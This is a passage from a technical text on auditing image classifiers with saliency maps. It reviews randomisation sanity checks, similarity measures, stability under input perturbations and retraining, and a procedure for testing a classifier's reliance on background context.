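The left-hand bracket is the effect of the context when the object is missing, and the right-hand bracket is the context effect on the photograph. The brackets are 1 and 0 for $f_{either}$ and 0 and 1 for $f_{both}$, so the average is 1/2 for both functions. A nonzero value therefore proves that the context matters in at least one of these two situations, but the value can be zero even when the context matters in both, because brackets of opposite sign can cancel.

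If the object and the context contribute separately, so that $f(o, c) = g(o) + h(c)$, the brackets are equal and the Shapley value is exactly the context effect. The signed sum of Integrated Gradients over the context is too, with the baseline as the replacement. Whether a classifier behaves this way for a given photograph and reference is something an auditor can check with four evaluations, since

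$$f(o, c) - f(o, 0) - f(0, c) + f(0, 0)$$

has to be zero. It is −1 for $f_{either}$ and 1 for $f_{both}$. But by then the auditor has already computed $f(o, c) - f(o, 0)$, the context effect itself, and no longer needs a map to estimate it. What a map can still contribute is a suggestion about where in the background to make the next change, whether to the reeds, the waterline or the bright signature in the corner.

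## Randomisation tests of whether the map depends on the trained model

A map can suggest a useful edit to the background only if it depends on what the classifier has learned. In a randomisation test, a researcher checks for this dependence by erasing what the network learned and seeing whether the map changes. If the map of the duck on the pond is the same for a trained classifier and for one with random weights, saliency on the water is no evidence that the classifier learned to use water.

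### Randomising the weights or the labels

Adebayo and colleagues proposed two randomisation tests in 2018. The weight test compares the trained network's map with a map of the same image after random numbers have replaced learned weights. In the cascading version, they randomise one layer or block at a time, from the output layer towards the input, until no learned weights remain. They also randomise single layers and leave the rest as trained, to see which layers a map depends on.

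In the label test, the researchers shuffled the training labels and trained a new network of the same architecture until it predicted the shuffled label for more than 95% of its training images. Large networks can do this by memorising, though they do no better than chance on new images. The researchers then compared this network's maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If the map of a CT scan stays the same when the network is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, the map cannot explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

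The weight test randomised Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet, in 17 steps. It also covered a small convolutional network and a fully connected one, each trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing). The label test covered only these two simpler datasets.

The researchers measured similarity in four ways: Spearman rank correlation with and without absolute values, SSIM, and correlation between histograms of oriented gradients (HOG). A HOG divides a picture into cells and records the edge directions in each, so two maps with the same outlines get a high HOG correlation. To calibrate the measures, they compared the real maps of 50 ImageNet images with random noise, and every average similarity was within 0.005 of zero. However, noise is an easy baseline to exceed, because two unrelated smooth maps can resemble each other much more than either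 resembles noise.

The gradient and Grad-CAM passed, but guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a Grad-CAM map pixel by pixel with a guided backpropagation map. The maps from both failing methods did not change in the cascading test, however many layers were random. The researchers also applied guided backpropagation to an X-ray from a challenge in which networks estimate children's ages from their bones. The maps from a trained network and from one with completely random weights were practically indistinguishable.

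The results for Integrated Gradients and gradient times input depended on the similarity measure. In the maps for a photograph of a junco, a small songbird, the bird's shape was still recognisable after the researchers had randomised several blocks. The maps also remained similar to the originals by SSIM, HOG correlation and the rank correlation of absolute values. But the signed rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

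Gradient times input can resemble the image even when the weights are random, because it multiplies the gradient by the pixel value. Random weights scramble the sign of the gradient, but bright pixels can still get a lot of saliency and black ones none. On MNIST the background is exactly zero, so the map shows the digit whatever the weights are. Adebayo and colleagues multiplied images by random vectors instead of gradients and confirmed that the image dominates the product.

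The signed correlation can be used to defend Integrated Gradients, but not its use in calculating a context share. The share uses the map's absolute values, which persisted when the model was randomised.

### The comparison with an edge detector

An edge detector, which marks sharp changes of brightness, would fail both tests because it doesn't use a classifier. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output with saliency maps from Inception v3. They found that the most similar maps came from guided backpropagation and its variants, the same methods whose maps barely changed under randomisation.

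They traced the resemblance to convolution itself, using a network with a single 3 × 3 filter $w$, followed by ReLU units and a sum over all positions. If $a_{ij}$ is 1 where the unit at position $(i, j)$ is active and 0 elsewhere, the gradient at a pixel away from the border is

$$\frac{\partial l}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{m=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+m}\, w_{km}$$

The gradient therefore depends only on which of the nine units around the pixel are active. On calm water the same units are active everywhere, so the map is flat. At the edge of the duck or of a ripple, the pattern and the gradient both change. This happens with a random filter too. The paper suggests only tentatively that something similar may hold for deep networks.

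An edge map is risky evidence because it can seem to confirm whatever an auditor already suspects. In a photo of a duck on water, it shows both the duck's outline and the ripples, so an auditor could find support for either as the feature the classifier uses. Adebayo and colleagues warn of confirmation bias for this reason.

A map that looks like an edge detector's output may still depend on the model's weights. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) tests a new method, whose maps can resemble edge maps, on 100 ImageNet images. The maps from before and after full randomisation had a Pearson correlation of 0.278 and an IoU of 0.042. The correlation suggests that some image structure remains. The meaning of the low IoU depends on the size of the selected regions, because two unrelated regions that each cover 8% of an image have an IoU of about 0.04 by chance.

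### Whether the task decides the result

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that saliency methods may fail randomisation tests because of the tasks used. An MNIST picture contains only a digit. If a random network responds to the digit at all, good maps of the random and trained networks will both highlight it, so the maps will agree even if the saliency method works perfectly. ImageNet photographs may have the same problem, since most show one centred object that determines the label. In causal terms, the task is a confounder because it determines both what the trained network learns and which images the researcher uses to compare maps.

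They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should look somewhere different from a random one, and compared the plain gradient with guided backpropagation on each:

- They deleted the bottom half of some MNIST digits and trained a network to detect the deletion. On intact digits, guided backpropagation gave clearly different maps for this network and a random one.
- They added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to name the addition and another to name the digit, both with 99% test accuracy. The maps highlighted whichever object determined the label.
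- They put two small ImageNet pictures side by side, for example an espresso and a baboon, and only the picture from one group of classes determined the label. After fine-tuning to about 77% test accuracy, the maps were positive only on the relevant picture. Maps from a random network, and from a pretrained one without fine-tuning, covered both.

Guided backpropagation passed every time. These results are close to an auditor's problem, since the second picture is a kind of context, but they rest on example maps that the researchers judged by eye, and the tasks are artificial. They also don't make the earlier maps more informative. If guided backpropagation produces the same map for a trained and a random network on ordinary photographs, an auditor learns nothing about the network's training from that map, whether the method or the photographs are at fault. The experiments do undermine the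 idea of a permanent list of good and bad methods. A published result applies to one combination of method, network, task and images, so the auditor has to run the test on the classifier under audit.

### What survives when only the top layers are random

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) blurred the 30 highest-scoring patches of each image, one after another, and recorded how quickly the prediction fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP, which score badly in the weight test, found influential patches considerably better than the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients did. The researchers acknowledge that the blurring test is also imperfect, because the altered images are partly implausible and the result depends on the alteration. A map of edges might also do well on ImageNet because the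 objects tend to have strong edges. Still, the two tests rank the methods differently, and Binder and colleagues give two reasons to distrust the ranking from the weight test.

One is that noise earns a good score. If two maps have zero covariance, the second factor of SSIM shrinks to

$$\frac{C_2}{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + C_2}$$

which is close to zero when the maps vary much. A method that returned fresh random numbers every time would therefore look extremely sensitive to the weights. Gradients of ReLU networks behave partly like noise, so some of the gradient's success in the test may have nothing to do with the learned weights.

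Cascading from the top also leaves the lower layers as trained until the end. The network is $f(x) = g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ contains the untouched lower layers and $g$ the random upper ones. If $\phi$ doesn't respond to a pixel, neither does $f$, whatever the weights in $g$ are, so a faithful map has to give that pixel low saliency before and after randomisation. In VGG-16 with everything above layer 12 randomised, the surface of a lake and areas of grass stayed unimportant, while faces and the outline of a fish remained visible.

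Regions with strong activations will also usually dominate the map even after randomisation. Suppose that one group of activations is at least $K$ times as large as another group of the same size, and that random weights with mean zero multiply them all. For $K = 5$, the probability that both groups contribute positively and the weaker one contributes more is at most about 6%.

Randomising a layer changes the output of some networks only a little. A ResNet has skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Binder and colleagues randomised one convolutional layer near the top of a ResNet-34, and the scores of the 1,000 classes were still clearly correlated with the original scores. An LRP map barely changed, which was correct, because the signal passing through the skip connection had not changed.

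They conclude that the weight test can show whether randomisation affects a map at all, but not which of two passing methods is better. Partial tests are still used. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), for example, reports a comparison in which only the last three feed-forward layers of VGG16 were random. If the maps stay similar in such a test, the cause may be the method or the trained layers below.

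### Two revised tests

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned these criticisms into two new procedures. The smoothed test removes noise before comparing maps:

1. Average the trained network's maps over 50 noisy copies of the image, as SmoothGrad does.
2. Randomise the network one layer at a time, starting from the input, and compute the average map again after each step.
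3. Compare each new average with the original one, using SSIM.

The advantage of the gradient methods shrank, as expected from Binder and colleagues' argument. The gradient maps from before and after randomisation became much more similar, while guided backpropagation was barely affected. But the largest gap between methods narrowed only from about 0.38 to 0.34 in VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 in ResNet-18, so noise accounts for a small part of the gap. Smoothing also changes which map is tested. An auditor who uses a noisy map needs to know how that map performs, and its average over 50 copies may perform better or worse.

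The entropy-based test does away with comparing maps pixel by pixel. It sorts the values of a map into 100 bins and calculates how evenly they are spread:

$$\xi(M) = -\sum_{b=1}^{100} p_b \log p_b$$

where $p_b$ is the fraction of pixels in bin $b$. The researcher then randomises the whole network, computes a new map $\hat M$, and calculates the relative rise

$$q = \frac{\xi(\hat M) - \xi(M)}{\xi(M)}$$

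The idea is that a random network should give a less orderly map. If 90% of the pixels start in one bin and 10% in another, the entropy is 0.33. If randomisation spreads them evenly over ten bins, the entropy becomes 2.30 and $q$ is about 6.

The entropy-based test takes little compute because it needs only two maps per image, but it ignores where the saliency is. Suppose the brightest tenth of the pixels lies on the duck before randomisation and on the water afterwards, with the same values. The bins hold the same numbers of pixels, so $q$ is 0, although the context share has changed completely. The test is therefore a poor choice for drawing conclusions about context.

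Hedström and colleagues applied it to ten methods on ImageNet, MNIST and Fashion MNIST. No method was consistently best, and guided backpropagation ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad, reversing the 2018 result. Random maps usually scored worse than in the original test, but in some settings LRP, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad scored worse than the random maps. They also rated how reliably each test behaved under small and large disturbances, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The original test scored between 0.52 and 0.69 across 16 settings. At least one revised test scored higher in every setting, but none exceeded 0.74.

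For an auditor, the most useful finding of Hedström and colleagues is that the maps changed much more when randomisation started from the input layer than when it started from the output layer (top-down). Randomising one layer at either end was enough to reduce accuracy on ImageNet to about 0.1%, which is chance. Guided backpropagation maps had seemed almost independent of the weights in the top-down order, but they changed when randomisation started from the input. The maps from all ten methods changed to some degree, so Hedström and colleagues count all ten as passing the yes-or-no test.

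### Vision transformers and the choice of similarity measure

The early tests used convolutional networks. A vision transformer divides the image into square patches and combines information across them by attention, a set of weights that the network computes for each image. In *qZACH-ViT*, Angelakis (2026) tested a small transformer for medical images. The transformer gives each of 196 patches a score for every class, and the average of these scores over the patches contributes to the class score. Its built-in saliency map consists of the patch scores, converted into positive numbers that add up to one.

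Angelakis compared this map and five others before and after full randomisation, on four images from each of seven datasets. The last column below gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical maps and increases the more they differ. Top-10% overlap would be about 0.10 by chance.

| Method | Cosine similarity | Rank correlation | Top-10% overlap | Jensen–Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
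| Built-in map | 0.963 | −0.163 | 0.109 | 0.0102 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.628 | 0.086 | 0.225 | 0.0890 |
| Grad-CAM on patches | 0.919 | 0.028 | 0.189 | 0.0373 |
| Attention rollout | 0.861 | 0.158 | 0.259 | 0.0210 |
| Attention rollout with gradients | 1.000 | −0.130 | 0.141 | 0.0000 |
| RISE | 0.999 | −0.076 | 0.096 | 0.0002 |

(Attention rollout traces attention weights through the layers. RISE hides random parts of the image and records how the score responds.)

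By cosine similarity, the built-in map hardly changed. By top-10% overlap, its most important patches after randomisation had almost nothing to do with those before. Both numbers are correct. Cosine similarity is

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

and it doesn't subtract the average first. The maps (10, 11, 12) and (12, 11, 10) have a cosine similarity of 0.99 and a rank correlation of −1. More generally, two uncorrelated maps with the same mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$ have a cosine similarity of about $m^2/(m^2 + s^2)$. If the values vary by 20% around a positive mean, that comes to 0.96. A smooth positive map will thus look stable under this measure even if training determines every detail of where it peaks.

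The choice of measure also reverses the order of the methods. Integrated Gradients changed most by cosine similarity and Jensen–Shannon divergence, but its top patches still overlapped at more than twice the chance level. RISE changed second least by cosine similarity and most by overlap. Angelakis calls Integrated Gradients the most clearly sensitive method under all four measures, but the overlap and rank columns don't support this. With only 28 images, small differences in the table mean little, but a contrast as large as 0.963 against 0.109 comes from the measures.

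LIME and a sampling version of SHAP show the opposite problem. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) reports tests on 565 ImageNet photographs with the standard transformer ViT-B/16 and two convolutional networks. On ViT-B/16 and VGG-16, both methods kept a HOG correlation of about 0.86 after randomisation, although their rank correlations were low. The software had divided each image into regions before running any network, so the region boundaries appear on every map. A researcher who used only the HOG correlation would reject both methods, even though their ranking of the regions had changed.

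A method related to LRP that the paper introduces failed more clearly in the same experiments. On ViT-B/16, the absolute values of its maps from the trained and randomised networks had a rank correlation of 0.454, the highest of all the methods, while the gradient and SmoothGrad stayed close to zero. The randomised network kept the trained weights of its normalisation layers, its positional embeddings and the layer that prepares the inputs to attention. These weights may account for some of the similarity, though the gradient's low values make it unlikely that they force maps to be similar. The researchers also compared the internal paths along which their method passes the score back to the pixels, and these differed greatly between the two networks. This dependence on training is lost when the method condenses the paths into a map, so it does not help an auditor, who sees only the map.

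The result was much clearer in another transformer, which classifies bird species and aircraft by their parts. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) reports that re-initialising the learned class prototypes reduced the rank correlation of the part scores from 1 to 0 on 200 test images, while accuracy on the birds fell from 92.0% to 1.5%. This change in the scores was to be expected, because they add up almost exactly to the class score. The scores describe parts and pairs of parts, so an auditor would still have to work out which of these belong to the background.

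The right similarity measure depends on the claim being tested. If an auditor claims that the most salient region is the pond, the relevant measure is the overlap of top pixels, not cosine similarity. If the claim depends on the signs of the saliency values, such as that water counts in favour of "waterbird", it can't be tested with a measure that discards those signs.

### What passing the test establishes

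Passing a randomisation test shows that the map depends on the model's weights in some way, which rules out a pure edge detector. It doesn't show that the map depends on the weights in the right way, since even random noise passes. Grad-CAM passed in 2018, but Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that it assigned saliency to a strip of the image that their modified VGG could not use.

An auditor can't take a saliency map's sensitivity to the model's weights as a sign that the map will fall on the object. Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, compared 11 networks, including two vision transformers, on pet photographs and chest X-rays. Pretraining made the maps more dependent on learned weights, but did not consistently make them agree better with outlines of the animal or the diseased area. Such agreement is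 not the same as faithfulness to the model.

A trained network is also easy to tell apart from a random one, because they differ in almost everything. The auditor has to distinguish a competent classifier that uses the pond from one that doesn't. Experiments with planted cues are a stronger check because they make that comparison directly.

A map that barely changes after randomisation fails the test, but it may still be correct if the classifier's output has also barely changed. If the output has changed completely, the map is useless as evidence of what the classifier learned from its training data, however sensible it looks.

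### Testing the context share

A saliency map can change a lot while the context share stays the same, for instance if saliency moves from one part of the pond to another. An auditor who uses the context share as evidence should therefore randomise the network and recalculate the share.

The result can be far from the share of the area. Take gradient times input, and suppose that randomisation makes the gradient independent of the image. The expected absolute saliency of a pixel is then proportional to its brightness, and the context share is approximately

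$$s_{random} \approx \frac{\sum_{i \in ctx} |x_i|}{\sum_i |x_i|}$$

Suppose the water around a black coot fills 70% of a photograph, and the average brightness is 0.8 for the water and 0.2 for the bird. A random network would then place about 0.56/(0.56 + 0.06), or 90%, of its saliency on the water. If the trained classifier places 85% there, an auditor who corrects only for area will find more saliency on the water than its size explains. Compared with the random network, though, training has moved saliency towards the bird. The 90% figure assumes perfectly independent gradients, which real random networks don't have, so the auditor needs to measure this reference value.

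The procedure is as follows:

1. Fix the method, its settings, the outlines of the objects and the class to explain for every image.
2. Calculate the average context share $\bar s$ of the trained classifier over the whole set of images.
3. Make $K$ copies of the classifier with different random weights in every layer, including normalisation layers and embeddings, and check that their accuracy is at chance.
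4. Calculate the average share $\bar s_k$ of each copy on the same images and for the same classes.
5. Count how many of the copies have a share at least as large as the trained classifier's, and compute

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{k : \bar s_k \ge \bar s\}}{K + 1}$$

With 19 random copies, the smallest possible p-value is 0.05, which occurs when the trained classifier has the largest share of all 20 networks. Averaging over images first matters because maps from the same network are not independent. Treating 500 photographs as 500 separate trials would make the evidence look much stronger than it is.

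The auditor should also compare the context shares image by image. If the same photographs have the highest shares under both the trained classifier and the random copies, then brightness, edges or the size of the bird probably explain which images look suspicious. The auditor should count blank maps separately, since their context share is undefined. In the experiments of *Playing the Network Backward*, LIME gave constant maps on a randomised ResNet-50 because the network's output no longer depended on the image regions.

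Networks trained on shuffled labels can serve as a second reference, but each needs a full training run and they are harder to interpret. To memorise random labels, a network has to recognise individual photographs, and it may well use their backgrounds to do so. A high context share could therefore accurately reflect what such a network relies on.

If the trained classifier's share of saliency on the context is well above those of the random copies, training has increased the saliency there beyond what the image and architecture alone produce. If it lies among them, even a 90% share is no evidence of learned context reliance. The classifier may still rely on the water, and the auditor will have to change the water in the image to find out.

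## Stability of maps under small input changes and retraining

A map can depend on everything the classifier has learned and still be poor evidence if a trivial change to the photograph reverses it. Take a classifier whose score is

$$f(o, c) = \max(o, c)$$

where $o$ and $c$ again stand for the bird and the water. Two nearly identical photographs have the values (1.00, 0.99) and (0.99, 1.00), and both score 1.00. The gradient is 1 for the larger feature and 0 for the smaller, so the context share jumps from 0% to 100%.

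| | (1.00, 0.99) | (0.99, 1.00) |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Context share, gradient | 0% | 100% |
| Context share, Integrated Gradients, baseline 0 | 0% | 100% |
| Context share, SHAP, reference 0 | 49.5% | 50.5% |
| Context share, SmoothGrad, noise 0.1 | 47% | 53% |
| Drop in score when the water is removed | 0 | 0.01 |

Integrated Gradients also jumps, because the same feature stays larger along the whole line from the baseline. SmoothGrad's attribution to the water is the probability that the water is the larger feature after noise is added. This probability is $\Phi\big((c - o)/(\sigma\sqrt2)\big)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and it changes gradually with $c - o$.

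The context effect barely changes between the two photographs. An auditor might report a context share of 100% for a classifier that loses 1% of its score without the water. The stable shares of about 50% estimate that loss no better.

### Why gradients jump

A network can compute $\max(o, c)$ with only one ReLU unit, since $\max(o, c) = o + \mathrm{ReLU}(c - o)$. ReLU networks are piecewise linear, so the gradient is constant within each piece and can change abruptly at the border between two pieces.

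Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, describe this geometrically. All the images with the same score form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. For $\max(o, c)$, the surface with score 1 consists of two edges of a square that meet at (1, 1), where the perpendicular turns by 90 degrees. To get a bound, they replaced each ReLU with a smooth approximation called softplus, $\frac{1}{\beta}\log(1 + e^{\beta z})$, which approaches ReLU as $\beta$ grows. If $n(x)$ is the gradient scaled to length 1, then for nearby images with the same score

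$$\|n(x) - n(x')\| \le \beta\, C\, d_g(x, x')$$

where $C$ depends on the weights and $d_g$ is the length of the shortest path between the images along the surface. On a strongly curved surface, this path can be much longer than the straight line, so two images that look alike can have very different gradients.

The researchers also altered photographs almost invisibly until each one's saliency map resembled the map of another, randomly chosen photograph. They did this with 100 ImageNet photographs for each of six saliency methods, including Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation and LRP. VGG-16 gave every altered photograph its original label, and the median change in its outputs was around 0.001.

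### Photographs altered to move the saliency

An auditor is more likely to encounter noise than an attack. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) tested both in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*. They used 512 correctly classified ImageNet photographs with SqueezeNet, a small network, and CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images, with their own network. They computed maps with the gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, a relative of LRP that compares each unit's activation with its value on a reference image.

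The random test raised or lowered every pixel value by a fixed amount. With a change of 8, presumably on the usual scale of 0 to 255, the original and altered photographs shared on average less than 30% of their 1,000 most salient pixels under all three methods. Unrelated maps of 224 × 224 pixels would share about 2%, so the maps still agreed to some extent, and their overall shape did not change much. As in a randomisation test, an auditor who relies on the context share should measure how much the share itself varies.

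Within the same limit, changes designed to alter the map reduced the overlap much further, while the predicted label stayed the same and the network's confidence did not change significantly. Integrated Gradients was the hardest method to attack. For one photograph of a trailer truck, the researchers moved the saliency onto a cloud above the truck. Anyone who saw only that map would suspect the classifier of relying on the sky.

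Part of the explanation is the number of pixels. For a score $g(w^\top x)$, where $g$ is a smooth function, a small change $\delta$ in the image changes every entry of the gradient by the same relative amount, approximately

$$\frac{w^\top \delta \; g''(w^\top x)}{g'(w^\top x)}$$

If each pixel changes by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, $w^\top\delta$ equals $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. If the $d$ weights are equal in magnitude and the weight vector has length 1, that sum is $\sqrt d$. It is about 55 for a 32 × 32 colour image, the size used in CIFAR-10, and 388 for a 224 × 224 one. This fits the finding that CIFAR-10 maps were harder to disturb.

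Ghorbani and colleagues stress that such results do not show that the methods are broken. If the gradient differs greatly between two images that look the same, the map may accurately reflect an unstable network. In the example of $\max(o, c)$, both gradient maps are correct, but it would be a mistake to generalise from either one to the neighbouring photograph.

### A shift that the network cancels

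In the experiments above, the altered image may have reached a different linear piece of the network. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, ruled this out by changing the input in a way that the network cancels completely. They added a constant $m$ to every image and subtracted $w^\top m$ from the bias of each unit in the first layer, so that

$$w^\top(x + m) + b - w^\top m = w^\top x + b$$

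Everything after this point in the network stays the same, including the output and the gradient.

"The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods" compares maps from a network trained on MNIST digits with pixel values from 0 to 1 and a second version of it made for values from −1 to 0. The gradient and guided backpropagation gave identical maps for both versions. Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients with an all-zero baseline gave different maps. Adding SmoothGrad didn't help, because it inherits the underlying method's sensitivity to the shift.

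Shifting the input can greatly change the context share. Suppose the score is $x_{duck} + x_{water}$, with brightness 0.2 for the duck and 0.8 for the water. Gradient times input puts 80% of the saliency on the water. If both values are shifted by −1, to −0.8 and −0.2, and the score becomes $x_{duck} + x_{water} + 2$ to compensate, the water's share falls to 20%.

The shift arguably changes the comparison as well as the encoding, because an all-zero baseline stands for a different picture on each scale, as it does in the inverted encoding of Clark and colleagues. Integrated Gradients gave the same map for both versions when the baseline was the darkest value in the data. But when Kindermans and colleagues shifted the images by a patterned picture instead of a single number, this baseline failed too. When they based the shift on a hand-drawn cat, the cat appeared in the map of a digit. Shifting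 the baseline by the same pattern would have solved the problem, because the method uses only the difference between image and baseline. An auditor therefore has to define the baseline as a picture and pass it through the same preprocessing as the photographs.

### Measures of stability

Several measures put a number on how much maps change. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, use a local Lipschitz estimate, the largest ratio between the change in the map and the change in the image:

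$$\hat L(x) = \max_{\|x' - x\| \le \epsilon} \frac{\|M(x) - M(x')\|}{\|x - x'\|}$$

Maximum sensitivity, from Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, leaves out the division:

$$\mathrm{SENS}(x) = \max_{\|x' - x\| \le r} \|M(x') - M(x)\|$$

The distance between two maps can give quite a different impression of stability from the Lipschitz estimate, which is the largest ratio found between that distance and the distance between the inputs. In the opening example, the gradient maps (1, 0) and (0, 1) are 1.41 apart and the photographs are 0.0141 apart, so the ratio is 100. If the photographs were ten times closer together, the ratio would be 1,000, but the maps would still be 1.41 apart. At a kink, where the gradient jumps, the Lipschitz estimate has no upper limit, and the reported figure depends on how close the search came to the kink.

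Finding the maximum also takes a lot of computation. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola allowed 200 evaluations per image, or 40 for LIME and SHAP, and tried only a few images on a ResNet. For one photograph of a dog, they found a nearly identical image that received the same label with a probability of 0.7307 instead of 0.7308, but a very different gradient map. Any such search gives only a lower bound on the true maximum.

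*Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (2022) proposes relative measures, because the values of different methods have very different ranges. Relative input stability compares percentage changes:

$$\mathrm{RIS}(x) = \max_{x'} \frac{\left\|\dfrac{M(x) - M(x')}{M(x)}\right\|}{\max\left(\left\|\dfrac{x - x'}{x}\right\|,\ \epsilon_{min}\right)}$$

The divisions inside the norms are pixel by pixel, $x'$ ranges over nearby images with the same predicted label, and the small constant $\epsilon_{min}$ prevents division by zero. Lower values mean more stable maps. Relative output stability replaces the denominator with the change in the class scores, $\max(\|S(x) - S(x')\|, \epsilon_{min})$, and relative representation stability uses the change in an inner layer. Relative output stability is the closest to an auditor's concern because it penalises maps that change when the scores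 do not. But when the scores don't change at all, as in the opening example, the result depends on the arbitrary constant $\epsilon_{min}$. Pixels with almost no saliency can also dominate the numerator, because even a tiny change in their saliency is a large percentage change.

These measures look for the worst case. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, instead average over ordinary changes. If $\tau$ is a random small change and $d$ a distance between maps, their Explanation Reliability Index is

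$$\Delta(x) = \mathbb E_\tau\big[d\big(M(x), M(\tau(x))\big)\big], \qquad \mathrm{ERI}(x) = \frac{1}{1 + \Delta(x)}$$

The index is 1 if the map never changes and approaches 0 as the changes grow. In other versions, the transformation $\tau$ duplicates a feature, shifts the data or replaces the network with a retrained one.

Even an index that runs from 0 to 1 depends on choices that the user has to report, so its values may not be comparable across methods. For the gradient map at (1.00, 0.99), with Euclidean distance and noise of standard deviation 0.1 on both features, the noise makes the water the larger feature 47% of the time. The average change is 0.67 and the index is 0.60. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.001 raises the index to 1.00. The index also depends on the map's units. Multiplying the map by 100 leaves the picture unchanged but lowers the index from 0.60 to 0.015, so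 maps need a common scale before anyone compares them.

### Why a constant map scores perfectly

All these measures depend on the difference between two maps. If a method returns the same nonzero map for every image, such as a bright disc in the centre, this difference is always zero. The Lipschitz estimate, maximum sensitivity and relative measures are then all 0 and the reliability index is 1, which are the best possible scores. Yeh and colleagues note that minimising sensitivity alone leads to this kind of trivial map.

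Sengupta and colleagues report that mutual information and the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion are more reliable than common gradient and Shapley methods. Mutual information and the Hilbert–Schmidt criterion measure how strongly a feature and the model's output are associated over a whole dataset. They don't explain individual predictions, so noise in one image has little effect on their values.

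Daroya, Sun and Maji (2023), in *COSE*, therefore combine two scores. Consistency is the average SSIM between maps when an ordinary change, such as a flip or a different brightness, leaves the prediction the same. (For a flip, they flip the map back before comparing.) Sensitivity is the average of 1 − SSIM when the prediction changes, either because the image has changed or because the map comes from an earlier stage of training. The combined score is the harmonic mean

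$$\mathrm{COSE} = \frac{2 \cdot \text{sensitivity} \cdot \text{consistency}}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{consistency}}$$

which is 0 for a constant map. Over eight types of model and five datasets, Grad-CAM had the highest average of seven methods, at 64.7%. It did badly with a ResNet-50 on a dataset of 200 bird species, where it scored 44.0% and Integrated Gradients 60.1%. Daroya and colleagues attribute its difficulties there to the large areas that it highlights.

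Requiring maps to change whenever the prediction changes is too strict. In a linear classifier with two classes, the gradient of the difference between the scores is the same for every photograph, so its absolute values give the same map each time, and that map is correct. Neither stability nor variation is enough by itself to show that a map is faithful.

### Repeated runs and retrained networks

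A map can also change when the photograph stays the same. LIME and sampling versions of SHAP use random numbers, so two runs on the same image and classifier can rank the regions differently. Fixing the random seed makes the map reproducible but doesn't make the ranking more certain. In *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026) ran LIME, SHAP and another method 50 times on each of 50 cases from four datasets. They found the largest $k$ for which the top $k$ features had clearly separate score distributions. SHAP generally separated more features than LIME, and on two datasets its scores were practically identical in every run. The datasets were tables of medical and business data, so the ranking of the methods may not carry over to images, but the procedure does. An auditor who claims that the pond is the most important region should run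 the method many times and check that the pond's scores stay clearly above the duck's.

Retraining has a larger effect. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, trained 30 networks of the same architecture on the same photographs, with different random starting weights and different orders of the training images. The 30 ResNet-18 networks were almost equally accurate, at 87.4% to 89.1%. For each photograph, the researchers computed the average map $\mu$ over the networks and the standard deviation $\sigma$ at each pixel, and from these a signal-to-noise ratio:

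$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\|\mu\|}{\|\sigma\|}$$

The table gives the average ratio on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. A ratio below 1 means the differences between networks are larger than what the networks have in common.

| Method | VGG-19 | ResNet-18 | ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| SmoothGrad with Integrated Gradients | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
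| DeepLIFT | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| SHAP | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| LIME | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Grad-CAM, intermediate layer | 0.75 | 1.17 | 1.25 |
| Grad-CAM, top layer | 1.37 | 2.36 | 3.17 |

The ratio is easier to interpret as the expected cosine similarity between the maps of two independently trained networks, which is roughly $\mathrm{SNR}^2/(1 + \mathrm{SNR}^2)$. With ResNet-18, this is about 0.13 for SHAP, 0.26 for the gradient and 0.85 for top-layer Grad-CAM. Some of Grad-CAM's lead may come from its final ReLU, which makes the average of its maps positive, and that average counts as signal. SSIM gave a similar order, except that LIME did somewhat worse, but the researchers computed it for only four images. The order also depends on whether the input or the network changes. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found LIME especially sensitive to small changes in the input, but it is more stable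 than the gradient under retraining.

Random starting weights account for only part of the variation. When Woerl and colleagues gave all networks the same starting weights, the average ratio for the gradient rose only from 0.69 to 0.83. Gradients tended to be noisier in deeper networks and less noisy in wider ones. SmoothGrad reduces the noise within one map but can't remove the differences between networks, because it averages only over copies of the image.

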